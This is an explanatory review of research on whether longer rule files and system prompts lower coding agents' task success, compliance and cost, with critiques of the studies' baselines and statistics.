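# Do more rules in a system prompt make AI agents worse at their tasks?

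## System prompts, rule files and the ways performance can fall

A system prompt is text that a developer places before a conversation to tell a language model how to behave. An agent is a language model that repeatedly calls tools, such as a file search or a test runner, and reads their results until it has finished a task. People who build software with agents steer them with rules, which are standing instructions that apply across many tasks ("run the tests before you commit"). These rules may be in the system prompt or in a rule file, a plain-text document with a name like AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that the agent loads when a session starts. Rule files tend to grow because, as *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) notes, people rarely delete old instructions. Researchers and toolmakers disagree on whether that growth makes agents worse at their tasks.

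Rule files are now common. A census cited in the same paper found agent instructions in 26.3% of 22,854 popular repositories on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found them in 66.2% of the more popular half of its sample and 50.2% of the less popular half, but it sampled only repositories to which agents had already submitted code.

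### How a rule reaches the model

A model processes text as tokens, each of which represents a word or part of one. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can use in one call, including both input and output. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, operates within that limit. The agent sends the prompt, and the model returns either a final message or a request for a tool. If it requests a tool, the agent runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The prompt grows with each tool call, and one user request can set off hundreds of them.

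*Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) presents in full a teaching agent called Ark, which has an 18-line loop and a 33-line system prompt. The first version of the prompt had 13 lines, and Valente added more as failures turned up. For example, when the model patched files it had never opened, Valente added a rule telling it to read every file before changing it. The model retains nothing between calls, so Ark sends the system prompt and the contents of AGENTS.md with every call.

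A rule file is often not part of the system prompt. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, delivers its rule file, CLAUDE.md, as a user message straight after the system prompt, according to Anthropic's *Give Claude context*. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) lists six sources of instructions for a coding agent: the platform's defaults, the system prompt, tool descriptions, descriptions of reusable skills, project files and the user's request. Rules from any of these sources reach the model as text, which alone cannot force it to comply. Anthropic tells Claude Code users that CLAUDE.md is context, and that blocking an action for certain requires a separate software check.

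What the model does with the text depends on attention, the operation by which each token draws information from the tokens before it. The model gives each of those tokens a score `s` and turns the scores into weights:

`w_j = exp(s_j) / (exp(s_1) + ... + exp(s_n))`

Attention weights are all positive and sum to one. If 100 tokens have equal scores, each gets a weight of 0.01, and if 200 do, each gets 0.005. Extra text therefore takes some weight from existing text, though the amount may be tiny. If the one token that matters scores 10 above the rest, it holds 99.5% of the weight among 100 irrelevant tokens and still 95.7% among 1,000. A model also computes many sets of these weights, so this arithmetic shows that dilution is possible but not how large it is. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes an "attention budget" that every new token depletes, and adds that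 n tokens form n² pairs, so doubling the text quadruples the number of relationships a model has to capture.

### What developers put in rule files

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, studied the individual rules in rule files. They collected 679 files from GitHub, 486 of them CLAUDE.md files and 193 in the Cursor code editor's format, and extracted 42,199 rules. They then dropped duplicates and fragments under 30 characters and kept at most 200 rules per repository, which left 25,532 rules, or about 38 per file. A language model sorted these into six categories, and its labels matched human labels for 87% of the 200 rules checked.

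| Category | Share of rules | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| Project-specific | 64.9% | where the project keeps its API key |
| Behaviour and persona | 10.8% | think step by step |
| Tools and process | 8.9% | run tests before committing |
| Code style | 6.5% | formatting conventions |
| Architecture | 5.8% | use a given design pattern |
| Safety | 3.0% | do not modify unrelated files |

Many entries in the top row are facts, such as the location of a key, which an agent can use to avoid a search but cannot break. A raw count of "rules" therefore mixes requirements with helpful information. The 30-character cut-off probably also shrinks the style category. "Use 2-space indentation", which Anthropic's documentation gives as an example of a well-written rule, has 23 characters and would have been excluded.

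Shanto and colleagues counted by file instead, across 3,387 files in four formats. On average across the formats, 81.2% of files have a section of dos and don'ts, 71.0% give build or install commands and 70.7% describe the layout of the repository. Only 29.9% cover security. *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025) reports that the average CLAUDE.md is 287 lines long, while Anthropic now recommends a maximum of 200.

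### Compliance, task success and cost

When someone complains that rules have made an agent worse, the complaint can be about any of three things.

Compliance is the share of rules applying to the task that the agent's output satisfies. All-rules compliance is the share of outputs that satisfy every rule. The gap between the two widens quickly as rules are added. If an agent follows each rule 98% of the time, and its lapses are independent, it follows all of five rules in 90% of runs and all of twenty in 67%. An agent may also satisfy a rule because it would have acted that way without the rule. Huang and colleagues withheld rules to see what agents do without them. On rules that go against that default behavior, all 12 models they tested scored 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points lower than on rules overall.

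Task success means that the work is right, such as when the tests pass or the answer is correct. Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) measured it alongside compliance in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*. They turned the contributor guides of 12 open-source projects into 823 automatic checks and applied them to 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real GitHub bug reports. Agents fixed the bug in 74.6% to 94.4% of runs, depending on the model and the agent software, but the runs with a working fix still broke an average of 7.7 of the roughly 22.6 policies that applied. One patch to the web framework Django passed the whole test suite but used `assertTrue` where the project's guide requires `assertIs`. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a similar case in *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*, where a patch to the Jinja project passed all 171 functional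 checks but left out the required changelog entry. When Dang and colleagues gathered the policies into one file for the agent to read, compliance rose by about nine points, but the rate of correct fixes hardly changed.

Rules can increase the steps, tokens and money an agent uses. The policies in Dang and colleagues' set average 12 words, so fifty of them come to roughly 800 tokens. An agent that makes eight calls sends them eight times, for a total of 6,400 tokens, nearly twice what Ark used on an average task. On long jobs the rules account for a much smaller share of the cost, and caching lowers the price of text that the agent sends repeatedly. Rules can also add steps. For example, a rule that requires a full test run adds a tool call even when the bug doesn't need one. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) summarises an earlier evaluation in which rule files written by developers raised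 task success slightly, files written by models lowered it slightly, and cost went up by about 20%.

### Number, length, content and conflict

If a team's file grows from 5 rules to 50, the agent has more rules to follow and more text to read. One of the new rules may also cause harm by itself, for example by leading the agent to rewrite code nobody asked about, and it would do so even in a file of three rules. More rules could also conflict with each other, since 5 rules form 10 pairs and 50 form 1,225.

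Rules in different files often conflict. Dawarich, a location-tracking application, has both an AGENTS.md and a CLAUDE.md; one tells agents to check JavaScript formatting with Prettier, the other with Biome. Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of matching sections from repositories with more than one format and judged that 16.1% gave divergent guidance, though none contradicted each other outright. Half of the pairs covered different parts of a repository, where different guidance may be appropriate. Anthropic warns that Claude may pick arbitrarily between two rules that contradict each other.

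Comparing a short file with a long one mixes all four changes together. To isolate length, a researcher would keep the rules fixed and pad the file with neutral text. To isolate the number of rules, the researcher would add rules while keeping the text the same length. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, partly separated the changes over 1,650 Claude Code sessions, with separate tests of file size, the position of one target rule, the number of files and the presence of a contradiction. The target rule was to put a fixed comment at the top of every function. Compliance stayed between 60% and 68% as the file grew from 25 lines to 500, with no detectable effect of size. But the padding imitated the usual topics of real rule files, so longer files also contained more guidance. McMillan also measured compliance with one trivial rule, not whether the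 code worked.

### One bug fix with 0, 5 and 50 rules

An invented case based on a task from Valente's benchmark shows how the outcomes differ. A small shop program accepts orders that have no customer or no products. The agent has to change the program so that it rejects these orders with a `ValueError`, one of Python's standard errors for bad input.

With no rules, the agent adds the missing check and passes every test. It also tidies up a neighbouring function, which it hadn't been told to leave alone. With five rules (make minimal changes, do not refactor unrelated code, run the test suite, install nothing new, leave the build settings alone), it follows all five, and its fix is correct.

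Suppose the agent now has fifty rules, twenty of which apply to this change, and runs twice. In run A, the fix is correct, but the agent forgets the changelog entry and writes a 93-character commit summary, over the 71-character limit. In run B, the agent follows all twenty rules, but its new check assumes that every customer record has an `id` field. When a record lacks one, the program stops with a `KeyError` instead, and hidden tests catch the mistake.

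| Run | Applicable rules kept | Every rule kept | Fix right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 rules | none to keep | – | yes |
| 5 rules | 5 of 5 | yes | yes |
| 50 rules, run A | 18 of 20 (90%) | no | yes |
| 50 rules, run B | 20 of 20 (100%) | yes | no |

Scoring only the rules would give run B full marks, and scoring only the tests would show nothing wrong with run A. The table also doesn't show why run B failed. The fifty rules may have distracted the agent from the problem, or a single rule, such as "keep functions short", may have led to a less thorough check. The agent might also have made the mistake anyway, since Ark made exactly this error on the real task, after passing all the visible tests, with far fewer than fifty project rules to follow.

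### Percentage points and paired comparison

Telling these explanations apart requires many tasks and some care with units. A percentage point is the difference between two percentages. In one of Dang and colleagues' set-ups, average compliance rose from 55.7% to 64.4%, a gain of 8.7 points, or 15.6% in relative terms. Papers report gains inconsistently. Dang and colleagues write gains in points with a percent sign, while He and colleagues, in a single abstract, report compliance gains as relative percentages (7.42% to 10.77%) and gains in functional success as points (5.79 to 9.09).

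A paired comparison runs the same tasks with and without the rules and looks at the tasks whose result changed. Some bugs are hard whatever the rule file contains, and comparing each task with itself removes much of the variance caused by these differences in difficulty. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which pairing reduces the variance of the estimated difference by a third without extra runs.

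Zhang and colleagues used this design on 58 tasks. With rule files drawn at random, 12 tasks went from fail to pass and 4 from pass to fail, a net gain of 8 tasks, or 13.8 percentage points. The other 42 did not change, so the statistical test uses only the 16 that did. If each of those were equally likely to change in either direction, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would occur about 8% of the time, so the gain could still be luck. Agents also give different results on identical runs, so some of the 16 might have changed even with the same rules. Running each task several times reduces that noise.

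There are three views on what happens as rule sets grow. The first is that every added rule reduces performance on the task, because the rules and the task draw on the same limited attention. The second is that capable agents can handle dozens of rules without performing worse, and may even perform better with them. The third is that the number of rules matters little, and the harm comes from rules that conflict, no longer match the project, or compensate for weaknesses newer models do not have.

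## The view that every added rule takes something from the task

The case for short rule sets comes largely from companies that build agents. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that had Codex write all of a product's code, about a million lines. The team first put all its guidance in one big AGENTS.md. Lopopolo reports that this failed, partly because so much guidance left less room for the code, the documentation and the task itself, and Codex then missed important constraints or worked towards the wrong ones. The team now uses a file of about 100 lines. Anthropic, based on its idea of an attention budget, similarly recommends the smallest set of useful tokens that produces the desired behaviour, though it adds that this set isn't necessarily short. Neither company published measurements with its advice.

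Both mainly express concern about large files. The strict form of the view is that any rule harms performance, even one the model would have followed anyway, because processing the rule uses capacity that the task needs. A researcher can test this directly by taking a task the model gets right, adding a requirement that its answer already met, and checking whether the model still gets the task right.

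### How SustainScore works

In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran this test in three steps on 21 models. They used 1,000 maths problems, 1,200 multi-hop questions (which require combining several facts), and short programming tasks, 164 from HumanEval and 150 from MCEval.

1. The model attempts every task with no constraints, and the researchers keep only the tasks it solves.
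2. They extract five constraints from each correct answer, one each for length, keywords, method, style and structure. Scripts produce the length and keyword constraints, for example by counting sentences, and a language model writes the other three.
3. They append the five constraints to the task in random order and give it to the same model again.

SustainScore is the share of these tasks that the model still solves:

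`SustainScore = average of J(M(x + C)), over tasks x where J(M(x)) = 1`

Here `x` is a task, `M(x)` is the model's answer to it, `C` is the set of constraints taken from that answer, and `J` is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model solves 800 problems, and still solves 760 of them when the constraints are added, its SustainScore is 95%.

In this design, the constraints can't cause a loss by making the task impossible, because the model has already written a correct answer that meets them. Qi and colleagues checked 200 constraints by hand, and 195 matched the answer they came from.

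`J` checks only the task, so a model can score 100% while ignoring every constraint. The score also can't show improvement, because the researchers discard the tasks a model fails at first. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with rule files, it would have counted the 4 tasks that got worse but missed the 12 that got better.

### How much the models lost

The six largest models, all from 2025, kept between 76% and 91% of their solved tasks on average.

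| Model | Maths | Multi-hop questions | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 85.0% | 92.6% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.8% | 83.2% | 84.7% | 88.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.8% | 77.4% | 90.1% | 87.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.5% | 73.0% | 86.6% | 81.4% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 80.7% | 74.5% | 74.8% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.3% | 83.6% | 50.8% | 76.3% |

GPT-4.1 mini lost almost half of its working programs, although it satisfies 90.9% of the constraints in IFEval, a standard test of compliance. Among the 15 smaller models, GLM-Z1-32B kept only 38.2% of its working programs. These are percentages of the tasks each model solved without constraints, so they can make a loss look larger than it is. For example, Claude solved 45.1% of the multi-hop questions without constraints, so losing 15% of those lowers its score by 6.8 percentage points.

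*SciMIF* (2026) adds some evidence from later models. It reports that GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-397B were less accurate in most scientific fields when questions came with constraints. But those constraints came from the benchmark, not from the models' own correct answers, so some of them may simply have made the questions harder.

Qi and colleagues gave eight models maths problems with 1 to 16 required keywords. The models satisfied over 94% of the keyword constraints on average, while SustainScore averaged 84%. Most of the drop in SustainScore came within the first five keywords, and the score then levelled off. This is a problem for the strict view, which predicts that the tenth keyword would also lower the score.

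The results for single constraints point the same way. Qi and colleagues tested each of the five constraint types alone on the 15 smaller models. The last column below shows the same models' average scores with all five constraints at once.

| Task | One constraint, worst to best type | All five constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 87.5% to 90.4% | 87.0% |
| Multi-hop questions | 70.1% to 77.4% | 68.4% |
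| Code | 70.0% to 87.4% | 63.9% |

In maths, adding one constraint hurt performance nearly as much as adding five. Either the first constraint causes most of the harm, or much of the loss has nothing to do with constraints.

### A fairer baseline

There is good reason to suspect the latter. Suppose a model solves a problem on four attempts out of five. If it succeeds on the first attempt, the problem enters the SustainScore set, and the model has a one in five chance of failing it the next time, even if what the researchers add has no effect. This can happen with easy tasks too. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models solve elementary tasks consistently across repeated runs and close variants, includes tasks that people find simple but models from several companies fail.

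Qi and colleagues set every model's temperature to 0, so that it chooses the most probable token at each step. At this setting, an identical prompt usually gives a similar answer, but not always the same one. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 6 to 11 different versions of a program per experiment at temperature 0, all of them correct. Adding constraints also changes the prompt, and any change can lead the model to a different answer. A fair baseline therefore needs a prompt that was changed without adding constraints.

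Qi and colleagues ran such a test on six models. To rule out length as the cause, they had a language model pad each maths problem to the length of its constrained version without changing the problem's meaning. They also tried putting the constraints before the task, which is closer to how a system prompt works.

| Model | Longer paraphrase, no constraints | Constraints after the task | Constraints before the task |
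|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.7% | 86.5% | 80.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.6% | 87.2% | 86.8% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-14B | 95.7% | 91.1% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 93.2% | 90.3% | 90.6% |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 97.9% | 89.9% | 87.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.5% | 91.3% | 91.4% |

The loss measured by SustainScore averages 10.6% when constraints follow the task and 5.4% when the task is only paraphrased. About half of the loss therefore occurs without constraints, although Qi and colleagues call the loss from paraphrasing negligible. Subtracting it leaves a loss of 2.9 to 8.0 percentage points, depending on the model. All six models did worse with constraints than with the paraphrase, which suggests that the effect of constraints is real, but it is much smaller than the raw loss.

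The order and wording of the prompt matter about as much. When the constraints came first, the loss relative to the paraphrase ranged from 1.1 points for Nemotron to 12.2 for Qwen2.5-7B. GLM-Z1-32B fell from 89.9% to 77.9% with a template that told it to think first and then write an answer meeting the constraints. Qi and colleagues conclude that the weakness is intrinsic to the models and doesn't come from how the instructions are written. That is hard to reconcile with Nemotron's result, since it lost almost nothing once the constraints moved to the front.

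This control included none of the six largest models. Claude's 96.7% in maths is within the range the smaller models reached on paraphrases alone, so the added rules may account for little or none of its loss. A baseline could matter more for the multi-hop questions, but none has been published. No model solved even half of them, so the questions a model did solve probably include many that it only just got right.

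### The missing control for code

The largest losses are in code, where Qi and colleagues report no paraphrase control. Other work suggests that a paraphrase baseline would be below 100%. *Brittlebench* (2026) made surface changes to HumanEval prompts without adding any rule, and scores fell. Splitting words did the most damage because models copied the splits into their programs, writing lines like `return numbe r`, which cannot run. Splitting words is a harsher change than paraphrasing, but formatting changes also lowered scores, though by less.

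A baseline of that kind could plausibly account for most of Claude's 7.4% loss on code, but hardly for GPT-4.1 mini's 49.2%. However, a large loss on code does not necessarily mean that the model reasoned worse. In one published failure, the task was to write a C function called `are_intervals_intersecting`, and one constraint required the word "close" in a function or variable name. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the correct logic but named the function `are_close_intervals_intersecting`. The program failed because the tests call the original name. The model could have met the constraint by using "close" in a variable name instead.

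Keyword constraints did the most harm of any type in code, with a SustainScore of 70.0%, compared with 87.4% for structure constraints. Errors like this one may be part of the reason. An agent that runs the tests would see the failure and could correct the name, but the models in this experiment had one attempt and no tools. Oddly, five of the six largest models have exactly the same code accuracy without constraints, 77.1%, which looks like a limit set by the tests rather than the models, though Qi and colleagues don't comment on it.

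### Why answers go wrong

Qi and colleagues read 50 failed answers and sorted them into two types. In an output specification error, like Gemini's, the model finds the right solution but presents it wrongly or leaves part of it out. In a reasoning error, the solution itself is wrong. In one of their examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out how many crabs three people own in total, while writing at least 18 sentences, using clear headings and avoiding the word "metal". It correctly found that they own 40, 36 and 46 crabs and wrote a section verifying those numbers, but gave the total as 86 instead of 122.

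In maths, models that answer directly made mostly reasoning errors, while models that write out long reasoning first more often made output specification errors. A clearer statement of the required output might prevent output specification errors but would do little to prevent reasoning errors.

To look for a mechanism, Qi and colleagues measured attention. At each step of an answer, they found the smallest group of tokens that together held half of the attention weight. They divided the constraints' share of that group by their share of the whole text, so a score of 2 means constraint tokens were twice as common in the group as in the text. Across seven models, failed maths answers had higher scores than correct ones at most steps, and the gap grew towards the end of the answer.

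Qi and colleagues suggest that too much attention to the constraints interferes with the reasoning. This would fit the view, but the evidence is a correlation. A constraint that is awkward for a particular problem could both draw more attention and cause more errors. To show that the attention causes the errors, someone would have to reduce it artificially and check whether the answers improve.

A rule might also do harm by ruling out a template the model relies on, rather than by drawing on a shared budget. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) tested two small models with trivial bans, such as on commas, bullet points or the word "the". GPT-4o judged their answers much less comprehensive under the bans. The paper attributes this to the models' dependence on familiar templates for their answers, which the bans ruled out. Llama's maths answers, which are short and use no such template, didn't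 suffer. If this is right, a single badly chosen ban can do a lot of harm, but adding many rules may do none if they leave the template alone.

Training seems to make some difference. Qi and colleagues compared models built on the same base but trained differently afterwards. At 32 billion parameters, the maths SustainScore was 92.8% for a model trained on direct answers, 92.2% for one trained on long written reasoning, and 95.8% for one trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. But the reinforcement learning model satisfied only 52.8% of IFEval's constraints, against 87.4% for the direct-answer model, so it may have stayed accurate by ignoring the constraints. That can't fully explain its higher score, because at 14 billion parameters the reinforcement learning model complied nearly as well as the direct-answer model and its SustainScore was still 1.8 points higher.

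### A format constraint and a maths problem together

The largest drop in accuracy in this literature comes from *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, in which Mittal (2026) gave three models a format constraint and a benchmark question in the same prompt. According to the abstract, one model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 93% to 27%. Kutomanov (2026) repeats the figure in *Instruction Capacity* and attributes the drop to a format requirement.

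The two percentages are for different tasks. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 93% on one problem with no constraint, and 27% on three problems in a row with a constraint. Mittal gives no result for three problems without a constraint, so the constraint's share of the fall is unknown. With five problems and a constraint, o4-mini scored 53.7%, about twice its score with three, which would be unexpected if the workload caused the fall. Part of the fall may come from the scoring. Mittal's program read the last number in the reply as the answer, so a required postscript containing a number could cause a right answer to be marked wrong. The program also capped replies at 2,048 tokens, some of which o4-mini uses for reasoning before it writes anything visible.

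The like-for-like results are more modest. Each cell gives accuracy without a constraint and then with one.

| Task | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia question | 88.8% → 88.9% | 92.2% → 91.5% | 91.1% → 90.7% |
| Multiple-choice question | 82.2% → 76.5% | 77.8% → 68.4% | 81.1% → 71.3% |
| One maths problem | 93.3% → 85.9% | 87.8% → 84.4% | 94.4% → 83.3% |

Scores barely fell on questions that only required recalling a fact, but they fell by 3.4 to 11.1 points on the harder questions. Scoring errors may again explain a little of this. For multiple choice, the program sometimes took the first capital letter from A to D as the answer, which can misread a reply when the constraint requires it to be all in capitals.

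Mittal also found the reverse, that the task can interfere with the constraint. The models met 86% to 89% of the format constraints when given only a short writing task, and 67% to 72% when five maths problems followed. Compliance fell most for constraints on the end of the reply. DeepSeek's compliance with a required closing phrase fell by 50 points when a single maths problem was added, though this figure is rough because it comes from only six prompts. The models still largely obeyed bans on commas or particular words. Some of the violations are debatable. In one case, DeepSeek rewrote a sentence without commas, as instructed, and then used commas in the separate maths answer below it.

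Compliance returned to 90% or more when Mittal labelled the constraint as important and repeated the reminder at the end. But those prompts also left out the original writing task, so the models had less to do. In a smaller test with otherwise identical prompts, the reminder raised compliance by only 1.7 to 5.8 points on average.

In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) provide the matched comparison that Mittal's headline figure lacks. They gave five open models (4 to 14 billion parameters) the same problems with and without a side task.

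| Main task | No side task | Remember three words | Count a keyword | Do extra arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 88.3% | 88.5% | 82.2% | 85.1% |
| Following a chain of facts | 97.2% | 95.9% | 94.8% | 94.3% |
| Analogies | 45.0% | 38.5% | 40.8% | 38.6% |

Remembering three words had no measurable effect on maths, so an added requirement doesn't always hurt performance, even in small models. Counting a keyword lowered scores by 6.1 points. The side tasks did the most harm on analogies, which the models already got wrong more than half the time. If coding agents behave similarly, a rule that adds work, such as updating a changelog, should hurt performance more than one that only forbids something, and the effect should be larger on hard tasks than on easy ones. The structure of the problem mattered far more than any side task, since scrambling the order of the statements across the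 whole maths prompt lowered scores by 34.4 points.

Gupta and colleagues also changed the models' internal state, a step missing from the attention analysis. They trained a small classifier to recognise the activations that cluttered prompts produce, then shifted the models' activations away from that pattern. On two sets of questions about long documents, scores rose by an average of 0.42 points on a 100-point scale. Either the pattern they found is only a small part of the problem, or their method corrects it only slightly.

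### A short prompt against an 800-line one

These experiments all use single questions, but *CP-Agent* (Szeider, 2025) reports a comparison using a working agent. The agent turns descriptions of scheduling problems and puzzles into programs for a constraint solver, runs them, and revises them using the results. Szeider began with a project prompt of about 800 lines, containing detailed procedures, catalogues of problem types and debugging advice, then cut it to under 50 lines. With the short prompt and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent solved all 101 benchmark problems in each of three runs.

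It is less clear how much worse the long prompt was. The paper describes the short prompt as "on par with, or better than" the long one in the main text and as outperforming it in the conclusion, but gives no scores for the long one. The long prompt was also mostly reference material and procedure, so the comparison is little evidence about the effect of the number of rules. It does show that a model that already knew the subject didn't need 750 lines of expert guidance, which is a weaker claim than that the guidance did harm.

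Szeider's other experiment, which comes closer to adding a rule, gave the agent a to-do tool for keeping a formal list of its tasks, with a status and priority for each. Szeider ran each of 40 problems three times with the tool and three times without it, using the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. On the 20 easy problems, success barely changed (59 of 60 runs without the tool, 60 with it), but average token use rose from about 15,000 to 44,000. On the 20 hard problems, successes fell from 52 of 60 runs without the tool to 45 with it.

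Szeider suggests that keeping the list distracted the agent in some cases. Haiku solved the wolf, goat and cabbage puzzle in all three runs without the tool and in none with it. On a number crossword, successes rose from none to two with the tool. Across the 20 hard problems, results were worse with the tool on five and better on three, so a different selection of problems might have reversed the result.

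## The view that capable agents absorb many rules or gain from them

Most of the losses in the last section came from models answering single questions without tools. A coding agent can reread a file, run the tests and correct a mistake, so even dozens of rules may barely hurt its performance. A stronger version of this view is that agents do better with rules, either because rules make them more careful or because rule files contain information they need.

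The main evidence that rules do no harm comes from *Guardrails Beat Guidance* by Zhang and colleagues, which covers over 5,000 runs of Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6. For their main experiments, they chose 58 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that the agent solved 30% to 70% of the time without rules. Tasks that the agent always solves or always fails leave little room for rules to have an effect, and in the screening runs, the results on those tasks were the same with and without rules.

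### Eight conditions on 58 bug fixes

In the first experiment, the team ran every task with no rules and with each of seven kinds of rule file. One was a curated set of good practices, and another was a random sample of the rules the team had collected from GitHub. The p-value is the chance of a split at least this uneven if the rules had no effect.

| Rules | Tasks solved | Fail to pass | Pass to fail | p-value |
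|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | – | – | – |
| Random | 63.8% | 12 | 4 | 0.077 |
| Curated | 63.8% | 14 | 6 | 0.115 |
| Popular | 60.3% | 18 | 12 | 0.361 |
| From the wrong domain | 58.6% | 15 | 10 | 0.424 |
| From the right domain | 56.9% | 11 | 7 | 0.481 |
| In shuffled order | 56.9% | 13 | 9 | 0.523 |
| In their original format only | 56.9% | 15 | 11 | 0.556 |

Agents did as well with random rules as with curated ones, and slightly better with rules for the wrong kind of project than with rules for the right kind. Zhang and colleagues conclude that having rules matters far more than their content. They attribute this to priming, in which structured text about programming makes the model work more carefully, whatever the details. They suggest a sharper test, which they did not run, comparing a full rule file with one sentence such as "follow best practices".

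The second experiment varied the number of rules from 0 to 50 and averaged the results of three runs. The success rate stayed between 59% and 67%, with no sign of decline. Zhang and colleagues advise developers that up to 50 rules are safe, at least for agents like Claude Code on tasks like these.

### Whether the gain is real

None of the seven gains is statistically significant by itself. With 58 tasks, the test can reliably detect only differences of about 15 points, and the largest gain was 13.8. Zhang and colleagues therefore rely on a sign test across the conditions. If rules made no difference, each condition would be equally likely to score above or below the no-rule run, and the probability that all seven score above it would be

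`(1/2)^7 = 1/128 ≈ 0.008`

This treats the seven comparisons as independent, but all of them use the same no-rule run. If that run scored low by chance, every rule condition looks good by comparison.

The earlier no-rules score of 50.0% was probably low by chance. In the second experiment, the agent solved 60.3% of the tasks without rules, averaged over three runs. Only the random and curated rules score higher than that, by about two tasks each. Popular rules tie with it, and the other four conditions fall below it, so there may be no gain for priming to explain. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the gap between the two no-rules scores and attribute part of it to variation between runs.

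The result on the number of rules is more reliable because it doesn't depend on that one run. A collapse somewhere between 0 and 50 rules would have shown up, but a loss of five points could easily have gone unnoticed, and that would matter to a team that runs thousands of agent tasks.

### Prohibitions and directives

The paper's title comes from its results on individual rules. A prohibition tells the agent what not to do, and a directive tells it what to do. Zhang and colleagues wrote 18 rules, tested an agent with them on 35 tasks, and then removed one rule at a time. With all 18 rules, the agent solved 65.7% of the tasks. Removing any one of seven of the rules changed that rate by more than 5 percentage points.

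| Rule removed | Form | Success without it | Estimated effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not refactor unrelated code | prohibition | 45.7% | +20.0 points |
| Do not install new dependencies | prohibition | 57.1% | +8.6 |
| Do not modify unrelated files | prohibition | 60.0% | +5.7 |
| Preserve backward compatibility | directive | 74.3% | −8.6 |
| Handle relevant edge cases | directive | 77.1% | −11.4 |
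| Read the existing test files | directive | 80.0% | −14.3 |
| Follow the existing code style | directive | 80.0% | −14.3 |

All three helpful rules are prohibitions, and all four harmful ones are directives. The other 11 rules changed the result by at most one task.

One plausible reason for such a pattern is that "read the existing test files" adds work to every task, even when it doesn't help, while "do not refactor unrelated code" applies only when the agent is about to refactor. Zhang and colleagues compare this with reward shaping in reinforcement learning, where a designer adds extra rewards to guide a learner. Badly chosen rewards can lead the learner away from the real goal, and the team expected directives to do the same to an agent. They also expected harm to build up to a sudden collapse as rules accumulated, but this didn't happen, and they now call the theory a metaphor.

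The statistical evidence is weak. Only one of the 35 ways to pick three rules out of seven picks exactly the three prohibitions, which gives p = 0.029. That figure depends on how large an effect must be for a rule to count as mattering. With a threshold of 7 points instead of 5, one prohibition no longer counts and p rises to 0.067; at 10 points it is 0.25. A test that uses the size of all 18 effects, with no threshold, gives about 0.13. The refactoring rule has p = 0.016 by itself, but one result that low is not surprising when 18 rules are tested.

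The labels are also debatable, since "preserve backward compatibility" means much the same as "do not break backward compatibility". If it counts as a prohibition, one of the four harmful rules is a prohibition and p is 0.14. The set contained two more prohibitions, on unrequested documentation and on changes to the build configuration, and the agent solved one more task when either was left out.

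A separate experiment on the 58 tasks compared sets of ten rules by type. Rules about tools and process, such as running the tests, did best.

| Type of rules | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Tools and process | 63.8% |
| Mixed | 62.1% |
| Safety | 60.3% |
| Code style | 56.9% |
| Architecture | 53.4% |

The table is weak evidence on whether prohibitions are better, because none of its differences are significant. The safety rules, which are mostly prohibitions, did not come first, though they should have if prohibitions were clearly better.

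How SWE-bench scores a patch may matter more than how a rule is phrased. The hidden tests check whether the bug is gone and whether anything else broke. A small patch is a safe way to pass, so a ban on refactoring helps, while following the code style doesn't improve the score. Zhang and colleagues accept that the same rules might not help on a benchmark that rewards broader changes. A maintainer who rejects badly styled patches has reason to keep the style rule, even if the agent fixes slightly fewer bugs.

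Research on wording does not show that prohibitions generally work better than affirmative instructions. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) tested how rephrasing an instruction affects whether models meet an exact-count requirement. One version with "avoid" lowered compliance by 20.5 points, but another scored close to the affirmative original. Lengthening the affirmative version lowered compliance by 6.7 points, and moving its key part later lowered it by 18.2, so length and position can matter about as much as negative wording. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines how bans backfire in Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, using prompts that have one obvious single-word answer. Both papers study compliance in short answers, which is quite different from an agent's success at fixing a bug.

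### Rules alone and in pairs

Zhang and colleagues also tested each of the 18 rules alone on 17 tasks that the agent normally solves. The agent failed at least two tasks with 14 of the rules, and four tasks with the worst. These failures are weak evidence that every rule hurts performance, because the agent solved only 88.2% of the same tasks when it repeated them with no rules. If each task has an 11.8% chance of failing anyway, about 11 of 18 harmless rules would show two or more failures, and two or three would show at least four, which is not far from the actual results. One of the rules with four failures, "do not install new dependencies", ranked as the second most helpful in the removal experiment.

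The last experiment tested whether the effects of rules add up. For each of five random pairs, the agent ran the 35 tasks with no rules, with rule A, with rule B and with both. If the effects add, success with both rules should be

`P(A and B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(none)`

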